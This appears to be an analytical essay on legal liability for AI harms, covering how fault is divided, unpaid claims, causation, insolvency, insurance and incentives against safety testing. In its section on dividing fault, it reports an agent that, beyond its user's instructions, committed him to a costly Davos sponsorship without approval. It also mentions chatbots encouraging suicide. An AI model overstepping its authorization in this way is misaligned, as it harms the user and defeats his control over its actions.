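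A 2026 Colorado law that replaced the state's earlier AI Act covers discrimination claims over important decisions that automated systems materially influenced, but not ordinary accidents. According to Nguyen and colleagues, it allocates responsibility among developers and deployers by relative fault. A lender that used a biased scoring tool could therefore argue that the company that trained it shares the fault. This gives both companies a reason to be careful and stops a deployer from bearing all the blame for a flaw it couldn't see. If courts treat the shares as proportionate liability, though, an applicant would have to pursue both companies to recover full damages, and each would have an incentive to blame the other.

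Dividing fault for an AI agent's actions means reconstructing a long chain of decisions. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes using the interaction log to find the point at which the agent left the task its user had authorized. In one of its cases, which the New York Times reported in March 2026, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He couldn't pay for it, the organizers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

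In Yao's case, the crucial question is whether the agent asked him to approve that commitment. If courts took this view, developers would have a strong reason to make agents ask before spending money, which is an easy precaution. But they would also have a reason to make agents ask about everything. A user who approves fifty requests a day soon stops reading them, yet the log will still record that he agreed to each one.

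### When jurors blame the machine

In American courts, jurors often decide how to divide liability, and some would like to assign a share to the AI itself. An AI system can't be a defendant or pay damages, so jurors who blame it still have to assign that blame to someone else. California also bars companies from arguing in their defence that the AI acted autonomously.

Nguyen and colleagues studied how 199 Americans acting as jurors divided fault. Each read two of four stories, about a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of data. They first divided the fault among the victim, the AI's user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. After learning that the AI could not legally be at fault, they divided the fault again among the other three.

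In the first round, 36% of the participants whose answers passed the checks blamed the AI in at least one story. The AI received some blame in 97 of 389 judgments. Participants blamed it more often when the company had helped cause the harm, as with the data loss (37%), than when it had not, as with the weight-loss plan (about 10%). They may not have clearly separated the company from its product.

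One participant first assigned 10% of the blame for the leaked manuscript to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. When the AI was no longer an option, the same participant assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the company and 45% to the user. The company's share fell even though the AI was its own system. On a $100,000 loss, the company would pay $30,000 under proportionate liability, compared with $55,000 if it had absorbed the AI's share.

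How common such "blame leakage" is depends on the comparison:

| What should happen to the AI's share | Judgments in which blame moved to the victim or the user instead |
|---|---|
| The deploying company takes all of it | 71 of 97 (73%) |
| The three remaining parties' shares grow in proportion | 26 of 95 (27%) |

The first comparison suits someone who thinks a company should answer for its AI as it answers for an employee. American law adds an employee's fault to the employer's. In the Pennsylvania case *Spencer v. Johnson*, a jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer, and the court combined them into 64%, above the state's 60% threshold for joint and several liability. The second comparison follows what American courts usually do when one defendant can't pay. In *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman*, for example, the remaining defendants' shares rose from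 10% and 40% to 20% and 80%.

The second measure is more cautious because it doesn't assume that the company deserves all of the AI's blame. It implies leakage in about 7% of all judgments. That would change few cases, but in those the victim would lose part of the compensation or the company would pay less than its share. Listing the AI as a possible culprit, which a real verdict form would not do, may also have encouraged people to blame it. The participants decided alone after reading short descriptions, without hearing lawyers' arguments or deliberating with other jurors.

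Participants in the experiment also learned the rules that determine how much each party pays based on fault, and had a calculator that showed who would pay what. They rarely moved their answers across a threshold that would sharply change the outcome, and those who did gave reasons unrelated to the rules. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that states could apply joint and several liability to those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care, with little risk that jurors would adjust their findings to get around it.

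That would solve only half of the problem. In the manuscript example, the victim could collect $75,000 from the company, including the user's share. But the victim's own share would still have grown from 10% to 25%, and no rule about dividing a loss between defendants can recover the difference. Telling jurors to count the AI's conduct as the company's own would solve both halves, and would fit how the law already treats employees.

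The experiment did not test how liability is divided between developer and deployer, because it treated the company behind the AI as a single party. Nguyen and colleagues expect developers and deployers to settle their shares by contract, or in negotiations after the harm. A hospital that signed a contract capping the developer's liability at a year's fees has already settled the division, largely in the developer's favour.

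## Unpaid harm: claims never brought, proof that fails and companies that cannot pay

A developer and a deployer split only the damages that victims collect. Some of the patients whom the triage assistant wrongly told to rest will never sue, some will sue but fail to prove their case, and some will win against a company that cannot pay. The worked case, however, has mostly assumed that a liable company pays for all the harm. The fraction of the harm that the responsible party pays for is its paid share, *s*.

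### How much unpaid harm each rule can tolerate

If the hospital takes no precautions, it expects to pay 10*s* dollars per consultation instead of $10. If it takes moderate precautions, it expects to pay 3 + 4*s* under strict liability but only $3 under negligence, because due care frees it from paying for the $4 of residual risk. So it takes moderate precautions if

- 10*s* > 3 + 4*s* under strict liability, which means *s* must be above 50%;
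- 10*s* > 3 under negligence, which means *s* must be above 30%.

More generally, suppose due care costs *x*\* and lowers the expected harm from *H* to *R*. To induce due care, the paid share must exceed *x*\*/(*H* − *R*) under strict liability and *x*\*/*H* under negligence. These thresholds differ only because of the residual risk, *R*. This is awkward for advocates of strict liability, because a large residual risk is also their main reason for wanting it.

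The paid share also affects activity. The table uses the earlier assumptions that the hospital collects the full value of each consultation and that patients know nothing about the risk.

| Paid share | Strict liability | Net benefit | Negligence | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Moderate precautions, three groups | $19 million | Moderate precautions, five groups | $15 million |
| 60% | Moderate precautions, four groups | $18 million | Moderate precautions, five groups | $15 million |
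| 45% | No precautions, four groups | $6 million | Moderate precautions, five groups | $15 million |
| 20% | No precautions, five groups | $0 | No precautions, five groups | $0 |

Strict liability is somewhat better when victims collect most of what they lose, and much worse when they collect between 30% and 50%. Below 30%, the choice of rule makes no difference.

The table assumes that the paid share, *s*, is the same under both rules, but negligence victims have more to prove. Suppose a fraction *k* of the claims that would succeed under strict liability also succeed when the victim has to show carelessness. Negligence then needs *ks* to be above 30%, which is a lower threshold than strict liability's 50% only if *k* is above 60%. Strict liability therefore tolerates more unpaid harm if having to prove fault defeats or discourages more than 40% of otherwise good claims.

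This gives a way to value procedural reforms. India's consumer commissions mostly hold doctors to a negligence standard, so if cheap complaints raised the paid share from 25% to 35%, the hospital would start taking precautions. A rise from 5% to 25% would change nothing in the model, though some real hospitals would respond because their costs differ. The European presumptions of defect work partly by changing *k*, because the patient no longer has to work out what the developer did wrong.

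### Claims never brought

The best-known evidence on who sues comes from medicine. For the Harvard Medical Practice Study, published in 1991, doctors reviewed the records of about 30,000 patients hospitalized in New York in 1984 and identified 280 injured by negligence. Eight of them filed a malpractice claim. When the sample is weighted to represent the state, the share who filed is about 1.5%.

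The paid share of the harm was presumably higher than that, since badly injured people have more reason to sue. Hospitals also faced claims from patients the reviewers did not consider injured by negligence. Even so, the paid share would have to be twenty times the claim rate to reach 30%. This may be another reason studies find only weak evidence that malpractice law makes patients safer.

Victims decide whether to sue by comparing their own costs with what they might win, and ignore the effect on future accidents. In an example from Shavell, an accident that does $100 of harm is certain to happen unless the injurer takes a $1 precaution, which cuts its probability to 1%. Suing would cost the victim $200, so victims don't sue, the injurer doesn't take the precaution, and society loses $100. If victims were willing to sue, the injurer would take the precaution, and the expected total cost,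 including the rare lawsuit, would be $4.

AI could cause a lot of harm that never leads to a claim. If a company's chatbot wrongly refuses 10,000 customers a $40 refund, the harm is $400,000, but no single claim is worth a lawyer's time. Other victims never find out that AI harmed them. A patient who stayed home overnight on an AI's advice and suffered heart damage may blame bad luck. By contrast, a chatbot that encourages a teenager's suicide leaves a transcript, which helps explain why families have brought so many of the early cases.

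More lawsuits are not always better. Shavell notes that car accidents account for about half of American tort litigation, although drivers have other strong reasons to avoid crashing, so much of the money spent on those suits may do little to improve safety.

The paid share also leaves out a company's own legal costs and the bad publicity from lawsuits, both of which put pressure on it. Ramakrishnan cites empirical studies in which the reputational damage from litigation deterred companies more than the payments did. A large developer in the news may therefore behave as if its paid share were well above the true figure, while a clinic that gets no press coverage probably won't.

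### Proof that fails

A patient who does sue has to show that the advice probably caused the injury. Suppose 100 people having heart attacks follow the assistant's advice to rest, and all of them suffer lasting damage. Prompt treatment would have prevented the damage in 40 of them, but nobody can tell which 40. Each patient's chance of being among them is only 40%, so every claim fails. If prompt treatment would have prevented the damage in 60, every claim succeeds, and the hospital pays for all 100 injuries even though the advice caused only 60.

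Shavell describes an alternative, proportional liability, which makes the company pay each victim in proportion to the probability that it caused the harm. Let *p*(*x*) be the chance that the company causes an injury and *b* the chance that something else does. The probability that the company caused any given injury is *q* = *p*(*x*)/(*b* + *p*(*x*)), so its expected payment is

(*b* + *p*(*x*)) × *qh* = *p*(*x*)*h*,

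which is exactly the harm it causes. The court needs to know *p*(*x*), however, and for a new AI system it may have little idea.

In negligence, the victim must also show that the carelessness, and not merely the AI system, caused the harm. Weil argues that this requirement will often defeat claims against AI developers. A victim might prove that a developer skipped some safety tests, but would find it hard to show that those tests would have prevented a particular bad answer, because nobody fully understands the model.

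In the worked case, suppose the hospital spends $2 per consultation instead of the $3 that due care requires, and the assistant misses 6 emergencies per 100,000 instead of 4. Due care would have saved only 2 of those 6 patients, so each has a one-in-three chance of having been harmed by the hospital's carelessness. All 6 would lose under the usual standard of proof. The hospital would save $1 per consultation and pay nothing for the $2 of extra harm. Under proportional liability, it would pay a third of the $6 of harm, bringing its total cost to $4, compared with $3 for due care.

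Ramakrishnan thinks Weil's argument overlooks what courts do when requiring strict proof would shut out a class of deserving victims. If a company failed to warn of a danger, many courts presume that the victim would have heeded a warning. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. Courts also loosened the rules of proof considerably for people with cancer from asbestos.

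This is a good reply for flagrant cases. Ramakrishnan notes that courts relax proof of causation most readily when the evidence of carelessness is strong, so a developer that skipped safety testing is unlikely to win on causation. The hospital that spent $2 instead of $3 has a much better chance, because its carelessness was modest and its experts can honestly say that most of the injured patients would have been injured anyway.

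Under strict liability, the victim doesn't have to prove negligence but still has to connect the harm to a particular company's AI. The company can influence how easy that is. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, its logs may show who used it for a cyberattack. If anybody can download the model, victims may never learn which model the attacker used.

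Suppose hosting the model leads to 10 attacks, of which victims can trace 8, and publishing it leads to 20 attacks, of which they can trace 5. Each attack does $1 million of harm. Under strict liability, the developer pays $8 million if it hosts the model and $5 million if it publishes it, so it has a reason to choose the more dangerous option. Under negligence, if a court would consider hosting reasonable and publishing careless, the developer pays nothing for hosting and $5 million for publishing.

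In litigation over DES, a drug that many companies made in identical form, American courts once divided liability for untraceable harm by market share. That would work badly for AI because, as Shavell points out, market shares give the wrong incentives when one company's product is safer than another's. A careful developer would pay for harm caused by its rivals' models.

### Companies that cannot pay

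A company with assets of *a* that causes harm of *h* can pay at most *a*/*h* of it. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, after a 1986 article by Shavell. Negligence preserves the incentive to take care better than strict liability does, because a company with less money than the harm it might cause can still find it cheaper to take due care than to risk everything it has. Under strict liability, any shortfall in a company's assets reduces its care if it can adjust its precautions gradually.

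In Ramakrishnan's main example, a developer with less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in property damage, and the other, which is more profitable, carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability the developer loses everything in either disaster, so it picks the more profitable release. Under negligence, the safer release gives the developer a better chance of persuading a jury that it was careful, which would let it survive.

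Ramakrishnan's second example gives enough numbers to test the argument. A developer worth $5 billion could cause $200 billion of harm and can choose among three safety regimes. The last three columns show what each regime would cost the developer, including expected damages, if courts always identified due care correctly.

| Safety regime | Cost | Risk of disaster | Total cost to society | Strict liability | Negligence, advanced regime as due care | Negligence, comprehensive regime as due care |
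|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4,000 million | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2,010 million | $60 million | $60 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1,050 million | $75 million | $50 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million | $200 million | $200 million |

The comprehensive regime is best for society, but under strict liability the developer adopts the basic one. Under negligence, it adopts the advanced regime if the court requires no more than that, which halves the risk of disaster. If the court requires the comprehensive regime, the developer does better by ignoring the standard and adopting the basic regime, as it would under strict liability. Negligence therefore has an advantage when companies can't pay, but a court can lose it by requiring the comprehensive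 regime. Ramakrishnan accepts that the problem remains severe under either rule.

Ramakrishnan adds that under negligence, a company's lawyers can tell the board that following best practice might save the company after a disaster, whereas under strict liability it would not. This seems right, and this argument probably matters more in practice than the exact probabilities.

A company that has already caused a disaster may have even less reason to be careful. While it waits for the verdict, its best chance of survival may be a risky bet that could earn enough to pay the damages, and it has little left to lose if the bet fails. Ramakrishnan suggests that for a frontier developer, that bet might be racing faster towards superhuman AI.

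### Character.AI

The company behind Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, the first well-known AI company to do so with injury claims against it. It was valued at $1 billion in 2023. When it filed, it reported assets of between $50 million and $100 million, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), and it owed more than $50 million (Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*). In early December the company announced that a buyer had won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, which the court still has to approve. Five awards the size of the $6 million verdict against Meta and YouTube would use up nearly all of that money, leaving little for other creditors.

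Lawsuits were only part of the cause of Character.AI's bankruptcy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a filing that attributes the bankruptcy to high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". The company was losing $8–9 million a month, largely on computing. Earlier in the year, it had agreed to settle five cases, including Megan Garcia's, but it still faced other claims, including a complaint by Kentucky. The filings Bot Mutiny reviewed do not explain how the bankruptcy will treat the lawsuits.

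Even while losing money, Character.AI took the precaution of banning open-ended chats for under-18s, perhaps because lawsuits and regulators threatened a business that its owners still hoped to save. But a victim who sues now is competing for limited funds. A buyer in a bankruptcy sale also doesn't normally take on the old company's debts, so the platform can carry on without them. The states tried to prevent a completely fresh start by telling the court that any sale had to address "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues", as Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports.

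Garcia had also sued Google, which can pay. Shavell's list of remedies includes holding a richer company liable for harm caused by a poorer one, provided that the richer company has some control over the risk. Courts could do this more widely with the large companies that finance and supply AI start-ups, but those companies might then stop supplying the riskiest start-ups, as DuPont did with makers of medical implants.

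### Larger damages

If injurers pay for only a fraction *s* of the harm they cause, a court can restore their incentives by multiplying damages by 1/*s*. If only a quarter of the victims of missed emergencies collect, the court should award each of those who do $400,000 instead of $100,000. The hospital would then again expect to pay $10 per consultation if it took no precautions.

A court would have to estimate *s*, and the estimate would soon go out of date, because larger awards attract more claims. The multiplier also doesn't help with insolvency, because a company that can't pay $100 million can't pay $400 million either.

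American courts can award punitive damages, which exceed the harm, for outrageous or reckless conduct. Shavell would instead base them on the chance of escaping liability, so a company that dumps toxic waste at night would pay extra, while one that causes an equally bad but obvious accident would not. The two tests can give opposite results for AI. Encouraging a suicide looks outrageous, but a chatbot's transcript makes the case comparatively easy to bring. A company whose triage assistant quietly misses heart attacks is more likely to escape liability, but those errors would not make a jury angry.

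Weil has proposed awarding punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse, to account for disasters that no company could pay for. Suppose that one in every 100 breaches like the one at Hugging Face would do $50 billion of damage. Each breach then carries $500 million of expected damage from such a disaster. A developer worth $5 billion could pay $500 million after the first breach, but could pay only a tenth of the $50 billion if the disaster happened. Shavell makes a similar point about taxing risky activities in advance. The logic is sound, but the one-in-100 rate is invented for this example, and a jury would also have to invent a rate.

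### Insurance

Governments can also require companies to buy liability insurance, as most do with drivers. If an insurer covered all $200 billion of harm in Ramakrishnan's second example and charged a premium equal to the expected loss, the premium would be $4 billion with no safety regime and $200 million with the comprehensive one. Adding the cost of each regime to its premium gives the figures in the column for society's total cost, so the developer would choose the comprehensive regime. But if the insurer couldn't tell the regimes apart and charged the same premium for each, the developer would choose no safety regime. Shavell therefore notes that when insurers can't observe precautions, forbidding liability insurance may be better than requiring it.

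Insurers are pulling back from covering AI. Commercial general liability, the standard American policy for business accidents, now often comes with an optional clause that excludes generative AI. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, counted 2,369 records of such exclusions in force in August, with no replacement cover available from state-licensed insurers. By November the exclusions were spreading to professional liability policies (Lucas, 2026, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*). Many other policies don't mention AI, which could lead to disputes over claims (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*).

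Many companies have lost insurance cover for AI without buying a policy to replace it, according to Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence about AI risks to insurers (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*). Kenneally has a commercial reason to stress the gap, but the trade press broadly agrees that it exists.

An insurance exclusion can improve a company's incentives. A large hospital chain that knows its insurance excludes missed emergencies will have to pay for them itself, so it has a strong reason to prevent them. A small clinic in the same position may go bankrupt and leave its patients uncompensated. The worst case is a clinic that wrongly believes it is covered, because it is not worried enough to be careful and cannot afford to compensate its patients.

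*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines whether insurance could do better for the largest developers. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research. Insurance weakens a company's incentive to be careful, an effect called moral hazard, but an insurer can counter this by monitoring its customers, charging riskier ones more, refusing cover or paying for safety research. Insurance reduces harm only if these efforts outweigh the moral hazard.

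Trout sees the most potential for insurance where other incentives are weakest, in rare catastrophes that harm people who aren't customers. An insurer might correct several distortions in frontier AI. Developers may be unable to pay for the worst accidents, they are racing for market share, each gains only part of the benefit of its safety research, and their founders tend to be overconfident.

Trout does not expect the market to solve this unaided, and proposes requiring a few major developers to insure against the catastrophic risks that normal policies exclude. A single specialised insurer would provide the cover, ideally a mutual owned by its customers. Developers could not meet the requirement by setting up their own insurers. Trout thinks a broad requirement to buy ordinary cover would be a mistake.

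If one developer's disaster raises the bill for every member of a mutual, its rivals, who have the expertise to inspect its safety work, also have a reason to do so. But they would be inspecting one another while racing to release similar models, and might all prefer lenient standards. Critics of regulation by insurance give examples of insurers that underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged them to tick boxes and hide information. A single insurer would have less reason to underprice, but it would still have to price the risk of an event that has never happened.

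The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps American nuclear operators' liability for radiological accidents at the most insurance that the industry can obtain. *Catastrophic Liability* suggests that a similar cap could persuade AI developers to accept strict safety standards in return. The paper acknowledges that a cap limits what victims receive without reducing the harm a disaster does. The bargain is worthwhile only if the standards prevent more harm than the lost liability would have.

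### Reasons not to test

Companies have a reason not to create evidence that would help victims prove their cases. Suppose a developer suspects that its model has a flaw that will cause $50 million of harm. If it does nothing, victims can prove enough to collect 20%, or $10 million. If it tests the model and fixes what it finds, the harm falls to $20 million, but the test report helps the remaining victims collect 80% of their losses, or $16 million. Testing prevents $30 million of harm but raises the developer's liability by $6 million, even if the test is free.

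Ramakrishnan argues that this could be worse for AI than for most products. Regulators make other manufacturers test and report, but society relies heavily on AI developers to discover what their models can do. Test results can also show that a company knew about a danger and released the product anyway, which exposes it to punitive damages.

Strict liability partly solves this problem, because the victim no longer has to prove carelessness and the company gains less by hiding it. But juries still tend to award more for pain and suffering when a company behaved badly, and they can still add punitive damages. Evidence about what caused the harm also becomes more valuable to victims, because it is nearly all they need. The $6 million penalty for testing in the example arises under strict liability. Under negligence, a court might decide that a developer that tested and fixed its model had taken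 due care and owed nothing, in which case testing would save it $10 million.

*Catastrophic Liability* is more optimistic about openness. It cites interviews with judges, lawyers and insurers in the nuclear industry, who indicated that thorough records of good governance can reduce an operator's liability and make insurance easier to get. That is true for companies whose records look good, but a developer deciding whether to test a new model doesn't yet know how its record will look, and the most important tests are the ones likely to produce bad news.

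Legislatures could penalize developers that fail to look for problems. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages when a developer harms someone and had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the problem, or had not hired credible independent investigators. In the example, extra damages above $6 million would make testing the cheaper choice. After a catastrophe, directors who had not brought in outside investigators could be personally liable. They couldn't pay for the damage either, but the risk of losing their own savings might make them more careful than the risk of the company's bankruptcy would.

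Ramakrishnan doubts that these measures would be enough, and wants regulators or independent experts to check developers' safety work before anything goes wrong. An inspector could demand a test whether or not a victim could later find a lawyer, prove causation and collect from a solvent company.
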